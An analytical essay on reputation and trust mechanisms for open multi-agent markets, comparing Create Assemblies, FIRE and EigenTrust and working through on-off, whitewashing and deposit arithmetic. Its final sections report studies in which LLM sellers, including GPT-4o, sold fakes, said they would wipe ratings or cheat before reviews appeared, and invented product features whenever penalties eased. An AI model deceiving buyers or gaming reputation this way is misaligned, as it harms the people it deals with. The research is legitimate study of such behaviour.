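The argument is correct for CA as described. A provider's location determines which requests it hears about, so a provider with a perfect record hears about the same requests as a neighbour that has cheated everyone. Consumers also have no list of scores, so a provider can't look better to them by changing its name.

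An attacker has even less to exploit in CA than under random selection, where the system may still keep public scores. The only score in CA is a weight stored in the provider's own memory. A dishonest provider could set the weight to 0.99, or ignore it and accept every request, so it has no need to earn a high weight by serving well. For the same reason, the weights do not stop a provider that always serves badly, and the paper proposes financial penalties for that case.

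The broadcast alone would not protect against on-off attacks. In ConTrust, another model that *A biologically Inspired Trust Model* describes, consumers also broadcast their tasks and providers decide whether to volunteer. But the consumer then compares the volunteers' trustworthiness, using their capability, commitment and feedback on earlier jobs, and picks one. Because a good score helps a provider get the job, a provider can again benefit from alternating between good and bad service. Adding such a step to CA, perhaps to help consumers avoid the worst volunteers, would remove the protection.

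The attacks also regain some of their value if consumers use CA only some of the time. *Using Deep Q-Learning to Dynamically Toggle between Push/Pull Actions* describes a consumer that decides in each round whether to broadcast its task, as in CA, or to select a provider with FIRE, a trust model in which consumers choose. It learns by trial and error, with its gain from the service as the reward. It uses nine indicators, such as estimates of how many providers have recently been replaced, to guess how its surroundings are changing. This consumer performed consistently across changing conditions, whereas CA and FIRE each did badly in some of them. However, whenever it uses FIRE, providers with good records get more of its requests, so the attacks regain more value the more often it chooses for itself.

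The paper also claims that CA resists bad-mouthing and ballot-stuffing, since agents do not pass on recommendations. A consumer can still lie to the provider about the service. According to the paper, a provider that gets an unfairly low rating lowers its weight for that consumer and deals with it less in future, which punishes the liar.

But the lie also affects other consumers, because new weights start from the average of the old ones. Suppose a capable newcomer serves its first consumer well and the consumer reports a failure. The newcomer's weight falls to 0.45, and it turns down everyone else who asks for that task, just as an incompetent provider would, until good work on an easier version gives it another chance. One false report at the right moment can therefore stop an honest competitor from offering a service for some time, even though ratings do not decide who is chosen in CA.

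### Why the weights themselves would be easy to exploit

CA's update rule does not contribute to its resistance to the three attacks. The figures below show this by assuming that consumers can see accurate weights and choose providers by them. They are calculated from the published equations with α = β = 0.1 and do not come from the papers.

A success multiplies 1 − w, the gap between the weight and 1, by 0.9, and a failure multiplies it by 1.1. One success and one failure together multiply it by 0.99, so a provider that strictly alternates between good and bad service raises its weight over time. If its weight starts at 0.5 and its first service is good, the weight reaches 0.93 after 400 services and 0.99 after 780, although half of them were bad.

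With f = 0.9, the update rule from the beginning treats a success exactly as CA does. After a failure, the earlier rule subtracts a tenth of the score, while CA subtracts a tenth of the gap between the score and 1. The two amounts are equal when the score is 0.5. Above 0.5, a failure lowers the score less in CA, and close to 1 it barely lowers it.

| Starting score | Failures in a row that leave it at 0.5 or more: update rule with f = 0.9 | The same in CA | Good services per bad one to hold the score: update rule with f = 0.9 | The same in CA |
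|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3 | 5 | 2.3 | 0.9 |
| 0.9 | 5 | 16 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 0.99 | 6 | 41 | 99 | 0.9 |

A provider with a weight of 0.99 still has a weight of 0.502 after 41 failures in a row. A provider starting at 0.5 needs 38 good services to reach 0.99, and can then fail 42 times before its weight drops below 0.5.

Under CA's rule, a provider can keep any weight over the long run while serving badly on 52.5 percent of its requests. The earlier rule with a threshold of 0.5 allows at most 50 percent, and a provider that cheats this often has a score near 0.5, so anyone who checks the score can see that something is wrong. Under CA's rule, the same provider could have a weight of 0.99. If consumers ranked providers by weight, they would soon find both cheats and honest providers just below 1.

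A larger β would help somewhat. Alternating good and bad service lowers the weight only if β is more than about 0.111. At β = 0.2, a provider needs 1.7 good services per bad one to hold its weight, so it can serve badly on 37 percent of its requests. Holding a weight of 0.99 still takes no more good service than holding one of 0.6, and a provider with the higher weight can still fail many times in a row without consequence.

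If consumers applied the 2025 rule to providers, one harmful service would immediately cut a weight from 0.99 to 0.45. But a single performance of 5 or more on a request for bad service removes the label and restores the consumer's weight for good service to 0.5, so an attacker could cheat one time in two as long as requests for bad service kept coming.

The slow decline of weights near 1 also affects honest providers in CA as it stands. The 2025 label applies only to performances of zero or less, so a provider that delivers 3 when the consumer asked for 5 has failed but never gets the label. If its weight was 0.99 when its quality slipped, it falls short 42 times for the same consumer before it withdraws.

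### How FIRE chooses

All the published tests of CA compare it with FIRE. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, designed it for networks without a central authority and took the name from *fides*, Latin for trust, and "reputation". A consumer judges a provider from up to four sources:

- its own ratings of earlier dealings with the provider
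- ratings from other consumers, called witnesses, which it finds by asking its acquaintances and following their referrals
- rules about roles, such as trusting any agent that has the same owner
- references that the provider has collected from past customers and presents itself

FIRE takes a weighted average of the ratings from each of its four sources, then combines the averages, giving more weight to sources with more recent and more consistent ratings. In the tests against CA, a rating loses half its weight every five rounds, and a consumer keeps only its last ten ratings of each provider.

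The consumer then either takes the provider with the highest trust value or tries one it knows nothing about, experimenting often at first and less as it learns. This is close to the highest-score rule, so a good record is valuable to a provider. In simulations by Huynh and colleagues, consumers who relied on their own experience needed more than 100 interactions to do reasonably well, and even then they did worse than consumers with access to references did after five.

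The references and the short memory also help an on-off attacker. A provider chooses which references to show, and Huynh and colleagues expect a rational one to show only its best. A consumer that keeps only its last ten ratings of a provider has no record of a bad service after ten more dealings. Salehi-Abari and White proved that FIRE, among other models, is vulnerable to cyclical cheating.

### The simulations

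The simulation places 100 providers and 500 consumers at random positions on a sphere. Ten providers are good, 40 ordinary and 45 bad. The other five are "intermittent", with performances that vary at random between −5 and 5. A run normally lasts 500 rounds, and each consumer needs the service in between a quarter and all of the rounds. Only providers in a consumer's neighbourhood can take part in its request. The outcome measured is the consumers' average gain in their first interaction, their second, and so on.

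In Lygizou and Kalles's 11 experiments from 2024, a group that chose nearby providers at random always did worst. When nothing in the environment changed, FIRE was ahead for the first 38 interactions and CA was ahead after that, though FIRE had almost caught up by the end. CA was ahead when consumers came and went, because FIRE loses the opinions of witnesses who leave. FIRE was ahead when up to 5 or 10 percent of the providers changed in each round, because CA relies on what providers know about themselves and new providers don't yet have that knowledge.

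FIRE also did better than CA when providers had a 2 percent chance per round of switching type, for example from good to bad. Its consumers gained 3.15 on average, compared with 2.64 for CA's.

*A biologically Inspired Trust Model* reports 14 experiments with the new algorithm:

| What changed during the run | CA (2025 version) compared with FIRE |
|---|---|
| Nothing | CA ahead after the first interaction |
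| Providers' average quality drifted by up to 1 point, with a 10% chance per round | CA ahead early on, except in the first interaction; FIRE slightly ahead later |
| Providers switched type, with a 2% chance per round | CA ahead after the first interaction |
| Up to 2%, 5% or 10% of providers replaced per round | CA ahead |
| Up to 30% of providers replaced per round | FIRE ahead |
| Up to 2%, 5% or 10% of consumers replaced per round | CA ahead throughout |
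| Consumers or providers moved around | CA ahead after the first interaction |
| All of these kinds of change at once, with up to 2% of providers and 5% of consumers replaced | CA ahead throughout |

The self-assessment rule put CA ahead of FIRE when providers switch type. It raised consumers' gains by about 2 points on average over the old version of CA, which had trailed FIRE by only half a point. A provider that changes from good to bad now notices after one harmful service, whereas before it had to wear down the weights it had built up.

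The new rule also made CA less sensitive to provider turnover. As the replacement rate rose from 2 to 10 percent, the old version lost 4 points and the new one lost 2. FIRE lost only about 1 point over the same range, so the authors expected it to overtake CA at higher rates, and at 30 percent it did. About half of all newcomers are bad or intermittent, and in CA each of them has to disappoint a consumer before it learns that it should withdraw. FIRE's consumers can learn about a provider from others before using it, and can stay with a provider they already know. The first interaction is difficult for CA for much the same reason, since no provider has tested itself yet.

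A CA consumer can make up to five requests, each for lower quality than the last, before anyone serves it, while a FIRE consumer makes one choice. The papers do not account for the waiting time or the messages. Where delays are harmful, CA's lead would be smaller than these results suggest.

### Honest providers

None of the 25 experiments in the two papers contains an attacker. The analysis behind the 2025 algorithm assumes that providers are never selfish or malicious and always follow the protocol. The 45 bad providers are incompetent, and they withdraw when they discover this. CA's good results depend on these withdrawals, because its consumers have no other protection from bad providers.

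Some of the experiments look a little like the attacks. A provider that switches type at random alternates between good and bad service, but it switches on average once in 50 rounds, regardless of its score, whereas an on-off attacker times its cheating. The intermittent providers vary their quality all the time, but they too assess themselves honestly and step back after a harmful service. Replacing providers resembles whitewashing in that agents without a record keep arriving. However, these newcomers have the same mix of types as everybody else, while the agents returning to a market with whitewashers would mostly be cheats.

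Even with attackers added, the test world could not show how profitable alternating, whitewashing or always cheating is, because only consumers gain or lose anything in it. A proper test would give each provider a payoff for good and bad service, let some providers choose their strategy, and run the same strategies against CA and FIRE. By the argument of the previous section, alternation should earn less than constant cheating in CA, and it may well earn more in FIRE.

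*A biologically Inspired Trust Model* lists resilience to insider attacks, which include all three attacks, as needing deeper analysis. It adds that nobody has yet measured how accurately CA identifies malicious agents or how it performs as the number of agents grows. The claim that CA resists the three attacks therefore rests on reasoning alone, and the simulations are not evidence for or against it.

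## What a malicious provider can still do, and what consumers lose

A provider that gains nothing from a good score can still serve badly every time, and Lygizou and Kalles concede in *A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* that Create Assemblies (CA) does not prevent this. They argue that a provider in CA cannot attract requests by praising itself, but that a dishonest one can still accept a task it knows will harm the consumer. They add that honest service needs some other incentive once consumers no longer select providers.

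Under random selection, an always-bad provider gets no more than its random share of the requests. In CA it could probably get far more.

### Accepting every request

A CA consumer first asks for perfect service. Almost every honest provider fails its first such request and declines later ones, so honest providers usually serve only after the consumer lowers its request to good service. A dishonest provider can ignore its own record and accept the request for perfect service before any honest provider is willing to compete.

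This example is an inference from CA's published rules, not a reported result. Suppose a consumer has ten providers in range: one good, four ordinary, four bad but honest, and one dishonest provider that always performs at −10. The honest providers have already learned what they can do. On average, the good one performs at 7.5, the ordinary ones at 2.5 and the bad but honest ones at −5, which are the midpoints of the ranges in the simulations. Providers that accept the same request are equally likely to get it, and a consumer that receives a bad service does not ask again.

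| Quality the consumer asks for first | Who accepts | Dishonest provider's share | Consumer's average gain | Average gain without the dishonest provider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect (CA's rule) | Dishonest provider only | 100% | −10 | 7.5 |
| Good | Dishonest and good providers | 50% | −1.25 | 7.5 |
| OK | Dishonest, good and ordinary providers | 17% | 1.25 | 3.5 |
| No quality level; random draw from all in range | Everyone | 10% | −1.25 | −0.3 |

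CA's rule gives the best result in the table when all providers are honest and the worst when one is dishonest. Honest providers decline requests when they doubt their ability, and the dishonest provider takes those requests.

In the simulated world of the CA papers, 500 consumers make about 312 requests per round, or about three for each of the 100 providers if the requests were shared out at random. If the agents are spread evenly through the sphere, each provider has about 9 percent of the consumers in range, so a provider that accepted everything would get about 28 requests per round. If ten providers did so, they would receive about 60 percent of all requests. Limited capacity would lower these figures for a provider that has to do real work, but one that only pretends to serve can handle many requests.

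CA consumers keep no records of providers, so the same provider can harm the same consumer in every round. A consumer could keep a private list of providers that had harmed it and refuse their help. A malicious provider could then harm each consumer only once under one name, but whitewashing would become worthwhile again because a new name would not be on the list.

Malicious users of early file-sharing networks behaved much like the provider in this example. In *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina describe attackers who answered almost any query with a decoy file, whereas honest users could answer only queries for files they had.

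### Lost information and lost discipline

Routing requests by reputation score keeps consumers away from providers that would serve badly under any rules, and gives other providers a reason to serve well. An operator that stops using scores loses both benefits.

Suppose that 50 out of 100 providers are always honest, 20 always cheat, and 30 cheat as often as it benefits them. Identities are permanent, and consumers choose evenly among providers with a score of at least 0.6. The 20 constant cheats soon fall below that score and are no longer chosen, while the 30 opportunists cheat on one request in three, as in the earlier arithmetic. Consumers therefore get bad service on 12.5 percent of requests.

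Now the operator switches to random selection. The 20 cheats return, which would raise the rate of bad service to 30 percent even if the opportunists behaved as before. But the opportunists no longer have a reason to hold back, and when they cheat on every request, the rate reaches 50 percent. Of the increase, 17.5 percentage points come from no longer using reputation to avoid the cheats, and the other 20 come from the opportunists' change in behavior.

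The proportions are invented, and the balance between the two losses depends on them. Consumers lose mainly information if nearly all providers are either committed to honesty or impossible to deter, and mainly discipline over providers if most providers respond to incentives.

### Random and trust-based downloads

Kamvar and colleagues' simulations measure the loss of information. In their trust system, EigenTrust, user i first scores user j by the number of satisfactory downloads it has had from j minus the number of unsatisfactory ones. EigenTrust then sets negative scores to zero and rescales each user's scores so that they add up to 1.

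The system then combines everybody's opinions into one trust value per user, giving more weight to the opinions of trusted users. It starts with a rough set of values t and repeats the step

new t = (1 − a) × Cᵀt + a × p

until the values settle. Cᵀt is the sum of all users' opinions, each weighted by the current trust in the user who holds it. The vector p assigns trust to a few users known to be honest, such as the network's founders, and a is a constant below 1. Without the last term, a group of cheats could raise their trust a great deal by praising one another.

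When several users offer a file, the downloader chooses among them with a probability proportional to their trust values, except that with a 10 percent probability it picks a user with a trust value of zero. If the file is fake, the downloader tries another user who offered it. Kamvar and colleagues compared this rule with a purely random choice among the users who offered the file.

With 40 percent malicious users, about 87 percent of all downloads were fake under random choice and around 10 percent under EigenTrust. The gap was large partly because the simulated attackers linked to the best-connected users and answered many popular queries. A downloader that received a fake also tried again, so one search could produce several fakes. Most of the fakes under EigenTrust came from honest users, who sometimes sent out a bad file by mistake.

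The attackers could also serve some good files to gain trust. Kamvar and colleagues put 20 such attackers in a network with 53 honest users and varied the share of good files from zero to 90 percent. Under EigenTrust, fake files peaked at 28 percent of downloads, when half of the attackers' files were good. If an attacker serves more bad files than good ones, its scores eventually become negative, and other users stop trusting it. An on-off attacker facing a threshold of one half has the same limit.

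Attackers who camouflaged themselves by serving good files 30 percent of the time uploaded 1,850 good files to spread 5,000 fakes. Raising the share of good files above 20 percent added more good uploads than fake ones. With random selection, attackers could cause more fake downloads with far fewer good uploads. This agrees with the earlier argument that random selection makes alternation pointless, but consumers can be much worse off under random selection than when attackers alternate.

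Attackers did better when some served only good files and used the trust they earned to vouch for accomplices that served only fakes. With about 500 good uploads, such a group spread around 5,000 fakes, twice as many as attackers who mixed good and bad files with the same effort.

Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that EigenTrust has no defence against an attacker that sends a virus once in every 100 downloads. The honest users in their simulations behave the same way under every rule for choosing providers, so the simulations cannot show whether choosing at random would tempt them to cheat.

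### Choosing a seller in the laboratory

Experiments with people can measure what is lost when reputation no longer disciplines providers. *Competition fosters trust* (Huck, Lünser and Tyran, 2012) used a trust game, in which one player decides whether to trust another, who can then betray that trust for a profit. When the trusted players were anonymous, they behaved badly and the others did not trust them. When players could recognise them, efficiency quadrupled to a third of what full cooperation would have produced, which implies that the anonymous market reached only about a twelfth.

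Showing players everyone's complete history had no further effect. But letting the trusted players compete, with only minimal information about them, almost eliminated the problem. In this experiment, a record was of limited use to people who could not choose someone else to deal with.

*How Social Reputation Networks Interact with Competition in Anonymous Online Trading* (Bolton, Loebbecke and Ockenfels, 2008) gives a fuller account of the laboratory market described earlier, where sellers earned 15 by shipping an item and 35 by keeping the buyer's money. The experiment had 216 participants in six kinds of market. Some buyers met a new seller in every round, while others could deal with the same seller for all 15 rounds. Within each group, buyers either had no choice of seller, chose between two at a fixed price, or chose between two who set their own prices. All buyers saw accurate records.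 The figures below follow from the paper's regression estimates.

| Market | Buyers who bought | Sellers who shipped after a purchase | Share of the possible gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seller each round, no choice | 70% | 75% | 58% |
| New seller each round, choice of two | 90% | 91% | 81% |
| New seller each round, choice of two, sellers set prices | 91% | 79% | 78% |
| Same seller throughout, no choice | 86% | 93% | 79% |
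| Repeat dealings possible, choice of two | 94% | 83% | 87% |
| Repeat dealings possible, choice of two, sellers set prices | 87% | 78% | 74% |

Sellers shipped three times out of four even when buyers could not choose between them. Random selection would not produce this result, because these buyers could still refuse to deal with a seller that had a bad record. Huck and colleagues' anonymous market is the closest in the two studies to a market where past conduct has no consequences.

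Long relationships worked almost as well as choice. When a buyer was paired with the same seller for 15 rounds, sellers shipped 93 percent of the time even without competition, because a cheated buyer could refuse all further deals. When these buyers could also choose their seller, they switched in about one case in five, and the advantage of a long relationship mostly disappeared.

Price competition weakened honesty. An honest sale earned 15 at the fixed price but only about 8 at the average price that buyers paid when they met a new seller each round. Cheating earned 35 regardless of the price, which was over four times the honest profit instead of a little over twice. By the earlier formula, a market with price competition needs a higher selection sensitivity to keep sellers honest. Prices did not fall further because most buyers looked at reputation first. Buyers chose the seller with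 the worse record in only about an eighth of purchases.

These experiments involved students trading for small sums over a known number of rounds, so the exact percentages will not carry over to other markets. In all of them, though, consumers benefited much more from reputation information when they could act on it by leaving a provider.

### Rules between ranking and random choice

An operator can reduce the value of a high score without ignoring scores completely. The calculations below continue the earlier example, in which a provider earns 1 on a good service and 3 on a bad one.

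**Random choice among eligible providers.** With a threshold of 0.6, as calculated earlier, a patient attacker can cheat on 33 to 40 percent of requests, and a whitewasher can cheat on all of them if new identities are easy to obtain. Only a provider that always cheats and keeps its identity soon stops receiving requests. The risk of exclusion gives providers a strong reason to behave well when their scores are near the threshold, but little reason when their scores are above it.

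This rule works better than choosing the highest score against an attacker that builds a good record to get one valuable request. If 80 of 100 providers are eligible, the attacker has a 1.25 percent chance of receiving that request, however good its score is.

When consumers choose providers in proportion to their scores, a patient provider with a permanent identity does best by cheating on 25 percent of its requests, as calculated earlier. An always-bad provider's share of requests shrinks towards zero. A whitewasher does better because it always has a newcomer's score. If the number of requests per period is ten times the score, a newcomer starting at 0.5 gets five requests and earns 15 by cheating on all of them, minus the cost of its next identity. An honest provider with a perfect score earns 10.

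Even when new identities are free, a provider earns less by whitewashing than by being honest if newcomers start with a score below one third. In general, the starting score has to be below the ratio of the honest profit to the cheating profit. The drawback is that honest newcomers begin with less than a third of an established provider's business.

Proportional choice also keeps the best-rated provider from being overwhelmed. Kamvar and colleagues simulated 20 honest users who always downloaded from the most trusted user that responded. One user, different in each run, supplied almost all the downloads it could. When users instead chose in proportion to trust, the same user supplied 8 percent of the downloads. Both rules kept out fake files equally well.

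EigenTrust reserves 10 percent of requests for newcomers, who start with a trust value of zero and would otherwise never be chosen. But the system counts negative scores as zero, so known cheats can end up in the same pool and receive these requests without changing their names.

A reserve can make constant cheating profitable again. Let r be the reserved share, h the number of established honest providers and u the number of providers in the pool. A cheat in the pool earns more than an established honest provider as long as

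u / h < (g / m) × r / (1 − r)

where g is the profit on a bad service and m the profit on a good one. With g / m = 3 and r = 10 percent, the right-hand side is one third. In a market with 90 established providers, cheating from the pool therefore pays better until 30 providers share it. With a reserve of 1 percent, it stops paying as soon as there are three. An operator should thus keep the reserve small when few honest newcomers arrive.

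Kamvar and colleagues also describe an attacker that creates thousands of identities, each of which sends one fake file and disappears. These could fill the pool, leaving honest newcomers with almost no chance of being selected. They recommend making new identities harder to create. The reserve limits the damage, since even a pool made up entirely of cheats receives only a tenth of the requests. Established providers still have nearly as much reason to behave well as they would without the reserve.

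The following reasoning has not been tested. If consumers choose by highest score but no provider may take more than 20 percent of requests, the five best-rated providers share the work equally. A provider in this group gains nothing from a higher score, and can cheat until its score falls below that of the sixth-ranked provider. Suppose the sixth provider's score is 0.86. With a forgetting factor of 0.9, a provider at 0.95 loses its place after one bad service. With a factor of 0.99, it loses its place after ten in a row.

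A cap therefore works like a threshold set by the competition, and discipline is strong only if there are plenty of good rivals. An attacker at the top gets at most a fifth of the requests with one account, but it can get more by running several. As the cap approaches an equal share for everyone, selection becomes random, and both the attacks and the discipline disappear.

A cap of three requests per provider per round would also limit the dishonest provider in CA, cutting its share to about what it would get at random. However, somebody would have to count the requests, and the provider could get around the limit by using about ten identities.

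### When there is nobody to choose from

Sometimes scores do not affect selection because only one provider is available. A sensor may have only one neighbour in radio range, and a small town may have only one garage. In other cases, a system assigns the provider. A taxi rank gives the next passenger to the first car in line, and a server farm may pass each job to the next machine in turn.

Consumers can also have a choice of providers without benefiting much from it. In the simulated world used for CA, about 40 percent of consumers would have none of the ten good providers in range if the agents were evenly spread. Even with perfect scores, these consumers could do no better than an ordinary provider.

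Consumers who have to use the only provider lose no information by ignoring its score. A bad record hurts the provider only if consumers can do without the service. In *Pricing and Trust*, Huck, Ruchala and Tyran studied experimental markets where buyers learn a product's quality only after buying it. Monopolists that set their own prices charged a lot and delivered low quality. When the experimenters imposed a lower price, sales and quality both rose, and efficiency increased by 50 percent. Buyers could influence even a monopolist, because it wanted them to keep buying.

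A patient waiting for an ambulance cannot refuse the one that arrives. The dispatcher can still remove a crew whose record falls below an eligibility threshold, but a crew that understands the threshold can stay above it by alternating between good and bad service. If that crew is the only one in the district, removing it would leave patients with no ambulance, so the dispatcher may have to tolerate a very bad record.

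## Penalties tied to each transaction

Customers of the only garage in town cannot punish a bad repair by going elsewhere, but they can demand their money back. Such a penalty can deter bad service regardless of how a provider gets its customers. Whether it also keeps on-off attacks and whitewashing unprofitable depends on whether it is triggered by the provider's accumulated record or by proof that a particular service was bad.

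### Penalties that follow the record

*A biologically Inspired Trust Model for Open Multi-Agent Systems* suggests using financial penalties from existing schemes in Create Assemblies (CA). Two of these schemes base the penalty on the record.

Alam, Zardari and Shamsi sort providers of connected-device services into three lists by reputation. White-list providers charge the highest fees and get priority, grey-list providers charge less, and black-list providers rarely get work. A CA operator could keep the tiered fees but drop the priority. Providers with good scores would then earn more on every request, so whitewashing and alternation could again pay better than constant cheating, as in the earlier example of a bonus for good scores. Alam and colleagues found their scheme resilient to on-off and opportunistic-service attacks, but did not examine whitewashing.

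The other scheme, TrustCoin, gives each user of a content-sharing network credit coins at registration. Users gain coins for credible content, lose them for bad content, and need a minimum balance to publish. The balance works like a trust score with an eligibility threshold. If newcomers receive 10 coins, providers need 5 to serve, a good service earns 1 coin and a bad one costs 2, then a provider can cheat on one request in three forever, and a whitewasher can cheat three times per identity. TrustCoin makes whitewashing harder by registering users under a legal identity.

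The result changes if providers have to buy their coins and can sell them at a fixed price. Losing two coins then costs a provider the same amount of money whatever its balance, and a new account comes with no free coins.

### Penalties for one proven bad service

Suppose a provider puts up a deposit D before each service and loses it if the consumer proves that the service was bad. Consumers prove a share p of all bad services. If the provider earns m on a good service and g on a bad one before any penalty, a bad service is worth g − p × D on average. Honesty pays at least as well if

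p × D ≥ g − m

This condition does not depend on the provider's score, so good service never gives the provider a better opportunity to cheat later. If the condition holds, the provider gains nothing by cheating at any score, and if it fails, cheating is profitable on every request.

The table continues the earlier example of random selection, with 10 requests per period. A good service brings a profit of 1, a bad one brings 3, and a new identity costs 5. When a service is bad, consumers prove it 80 percent of the time.

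| Strategy | Profit per period, no deposit | Deposit of 2 per service | Deposit of 4 per service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Two good periods, then a bad one | 16.7 | 11.3 | 6 |
| Always bad, same identity | 30 | 14 | −2 |
| Always bad, new identity every period | 25 | 9 | −7 |

Constant cheating is still the best plan with a deposit of 2, but honesty is best with a deposit of 4. Alternation and whitewashing are never the best plan.

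A provider that loses its deposit cannot recover it by re-registering under a new name, and it needs another deposit for its next request. Blacklisting costs the provider money only later, and only if it keeps the same name. The deposit has to be the same for everybody, because if an operator asks reputable providers for less, a good score becomes valuable again.

Escrow is a related arrangement in which a third party holds the buyer's payment until the buyer receives the goods. In Kerr and Cohen's market, a seller earns a quarter of the price from an honest sale and all of it by shipping nothing. A refund alone therefore deters cheating only if more than three quarters of cheated buyers get one. If the seller also loses a deposit equal to the price, that threshold falls to three eighths.

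The deposit has to cover every job the provider has open. Suppose a seller has a single deposit of $100, loses $10 of it for each proven fraud, and does not have to refund buyers. If it collects 100 prepaid orders of $20 before the first complaint arrives and delivers none, it keeps $2,000 and loses $100.

Several recent designs for markets of AI agents use deposits or escrow. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) notes that in most current deployments the user pays in advance and bears the risk that the agent fails. It proposes an open standard for escrow, collateral, claims and reimbursement. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard that Gatta and colleagues describe, lets a client fund a task and an evaluator decide whether to pay the provider or refund the client.

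*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes that the provider lock up a deposit before starting. The work counts as successful unless the client disputes it within a set period and posts a matching bond. A fault found later harms only the provider's reputation. If reputation brings no business, that penalty does not deter a provider that can hide its faults until the period ends.

### An experiment with language models as sellers

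In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) compared reputation alone with reputation plus a deposit in a simulated online shop. GPT-4o played all ten sellers and all ten buyers for ten rounds, with five runs per condition. Sellers could make high-quality or low-quality items and advertise them as either. The platform fixed the prices, and buyers learned the true quality only after paying. They then gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, which became public after a delay. From a certain round on, sellers could wipe their ratings and re-enter the market.

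| What the seller does | Production cost | Price | Seller's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality as high quality | $4 | $8 | $4 | $4 |
| Sells low quality as low quality | $2 | $3 | $1 | $1 |
| Sells low quality as high quality | $2 | $8 | $6 | −$4 |

In the second version of the market, sellers could attach a "warrant" to a listing, a promise with money behind it. For a claim of high quality the amount was $8. A buyer who received a fake could challenge the warrant for $1 and collect the $8, which left the seller with 6 − 8 = −$2. If buyers successfully challenge a share p of the warranted fakes, a fake earns 6 − 8p on average. That is more than the $4 from an honest high-quality sale only if

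6 − 8p > 4, so p < 1/4

Deception therefore pays better per item only as long as buyers successfully challenge fewer than one fake in four.

The sellers' production budget makes cheating more attractive than this. A seller had $18 per round, enough for nine fakes, or for four genuine high-quality items and one cheap item labelled honestly. Nine fakes earn 54 − 72p, where p is the share that buyers successfully challenge, and the honest selection earns 17. If the money behind the warrants does not count against the budget, nine fakes earn more than the honest selection until buyers successfully challenge just over half of them.

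In every round, Lei and colleagues interviewed the sellers in the reputation-only market about what they would do in particular situations. Each question offered an exploitative answer and a more honest one. The sellers did not remember the interviews afterwards.

| Situation | Exploitative answer | Share of sellers' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exit: this is the last round | Switch to low quality | 100% |
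| Re-entry: many bad reviews | Start again with a clean record | 63.4% |
| Initial window: buyers cannot see any history yet | Sell low quality | 43.4% |
| Value imbalance: a good reputation is valuable | Cut prices to build one quickly, perhaps to exploit it later | 23.2% |
| Reputation lag: ratings appear late | Cheat before they appear | 16.2% |

These figures measure stated intentions, and the questions were rather leading. Every seller read in the re-entry question that past fraud had ruined its ratings, whether or not this was true. Another question was about cutting prices, which sellers in this market could not do. Some of the sellers' behaviour did match their answers. They re-entered an average of 10.6 times in each of these runs, and 26 percent of the items they listed were fakes.

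Re-entering could not have helped the sellers, because buyers had enough money to buy every item on offer, and did. Ratings affected neither sales nor prices, so reputation did not decide who was chosen in this market. As Lei and colleagues point out, a seller interested only in profit would have listed nine fakes in every round. The GPT-4o sellers cheated much less, perhaps because their instructions said that a higher rating might attract more buyers.

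**What happened with warrants.** The comparison between the two markets gave these averages per run:

| | Reputation only | Reputation and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality items sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Honest low-quality items sold | 95.2 | 83.0 |
| Total seller profit | $1,234 | $1,625 |
| Total buyer gain | $776 | $1,485 |

Fakes fell from 13 percent of sales to 3 percent, and both buyers and sellers earned more. The size of the effect is uncertain because sellers in the interview runs listed 131.6 fakes per run under reputation alone, almost three times as many as in this comparison.

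Nothing in the totals suggests that any seller lost its $8. With warrants, the reported profit of $1,625.40 is exactly the sum of 364.6 genuine items at $4, 83 cheap ones at $1 and 14 fakes at the full $6. The buyers' total likewise includes no compensation. Unless Lei and colleagues left the penalties out of these totals, buyers never successfully challenged a fake. Warrants were voluntary, so the remaining fakes were probably sold without one.

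A dishonest seller can thus avoid the penalty by not offering a warrant. Lei and colleagues show that this stops working if buyers refuse to buy supposedly high-quality items without one. A warrant costs an honest seller nothing, so not offering one suggests dishonesty. Where consumers take whichever provider they get, as in CA or under random selection, they don't refuse such sellers, so the operator has to make the deposit compulsory.

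**Sellers under pressure.** In further runs, Lei and colleagues posted bad news in a channel that the sellers shared:

| News | Fakes sold per run, reputation only | Fakes sold per run, reputation and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| The platform has raised its fees | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |
| A loan payment is due in seven days | 9.6 | 1.0 |

Warrants barely changed the number of fakes after news of a price war, although profits and buyers' gains were still somewhat higher with them. Lei and colleagues suggest that warrants are weakest when pressure squeezes the margin on honest sales. But the news changed no price or cost in the simulation, so sellers were reacting only to the text. Fakes in the reputation-only market were also far less common in all three of these conditions than in the original comparison, where sellers had no shared channel. Letting sellers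 talk may therefore have affected cheating as much as warrants did.

GPT-4o, released in 2024, is far behind the models of late 2026. A stronger model might well notice that ratings did not affect sales and that a fake without a warrant was the most profitable item to list.

### When nobody can prove a single case

A warrant is useful only if someone can establish that a particular item was fake. Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for platforms that cannot do this and see only how often buyers complain. Some misled buyers stay silent, and some satisfied ones complain by mistake.

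In each round, the seller's reputation r, between 0 and 1, recovers slightly and then drops by

c × (1 + λ × r) × max(0, D − τ)

Here D is the seller's complaint rate and c sets the overall severity. The tolerance τ is a little higher than the rate of mistaken complaints, so an honest seller normally loses nothing. The factor λ increases the penalty for sellers with a good reputation, because buyers question their claims less and complain less often. Yang and colleagues used a λ of about 3.6, so for the same excess of complaints, the penalty for a seller with a perfect reputation is 4.6 times the penalty for one with a reputation of zero.

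Yang and colleagues tested the rule on four language models. Honest sellers kept all their sales under the rule, compared with 89 percent without the tolerance, 91 percent under a flat penalty and 96 percent under the beta score. The rule also did better than every alternative they tried on all four models, counting harm to both buyers and honest sellers.

This penalty works through reputation and lost sales, so it depends on the record. Sellers invented fewer product features after their score dropped, then went back to inventing them once it recovered. This is the pattern of an opportunistic-service attack, though nobody had told them to carry one out. The pattern disappeared when the note that prompted sellers to reconsider stayed in their memory for the rest of the run. Without the note, the penalty barely changed how much they invented, so losing sales was not enough to make these models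 connect the loss with their own lies.

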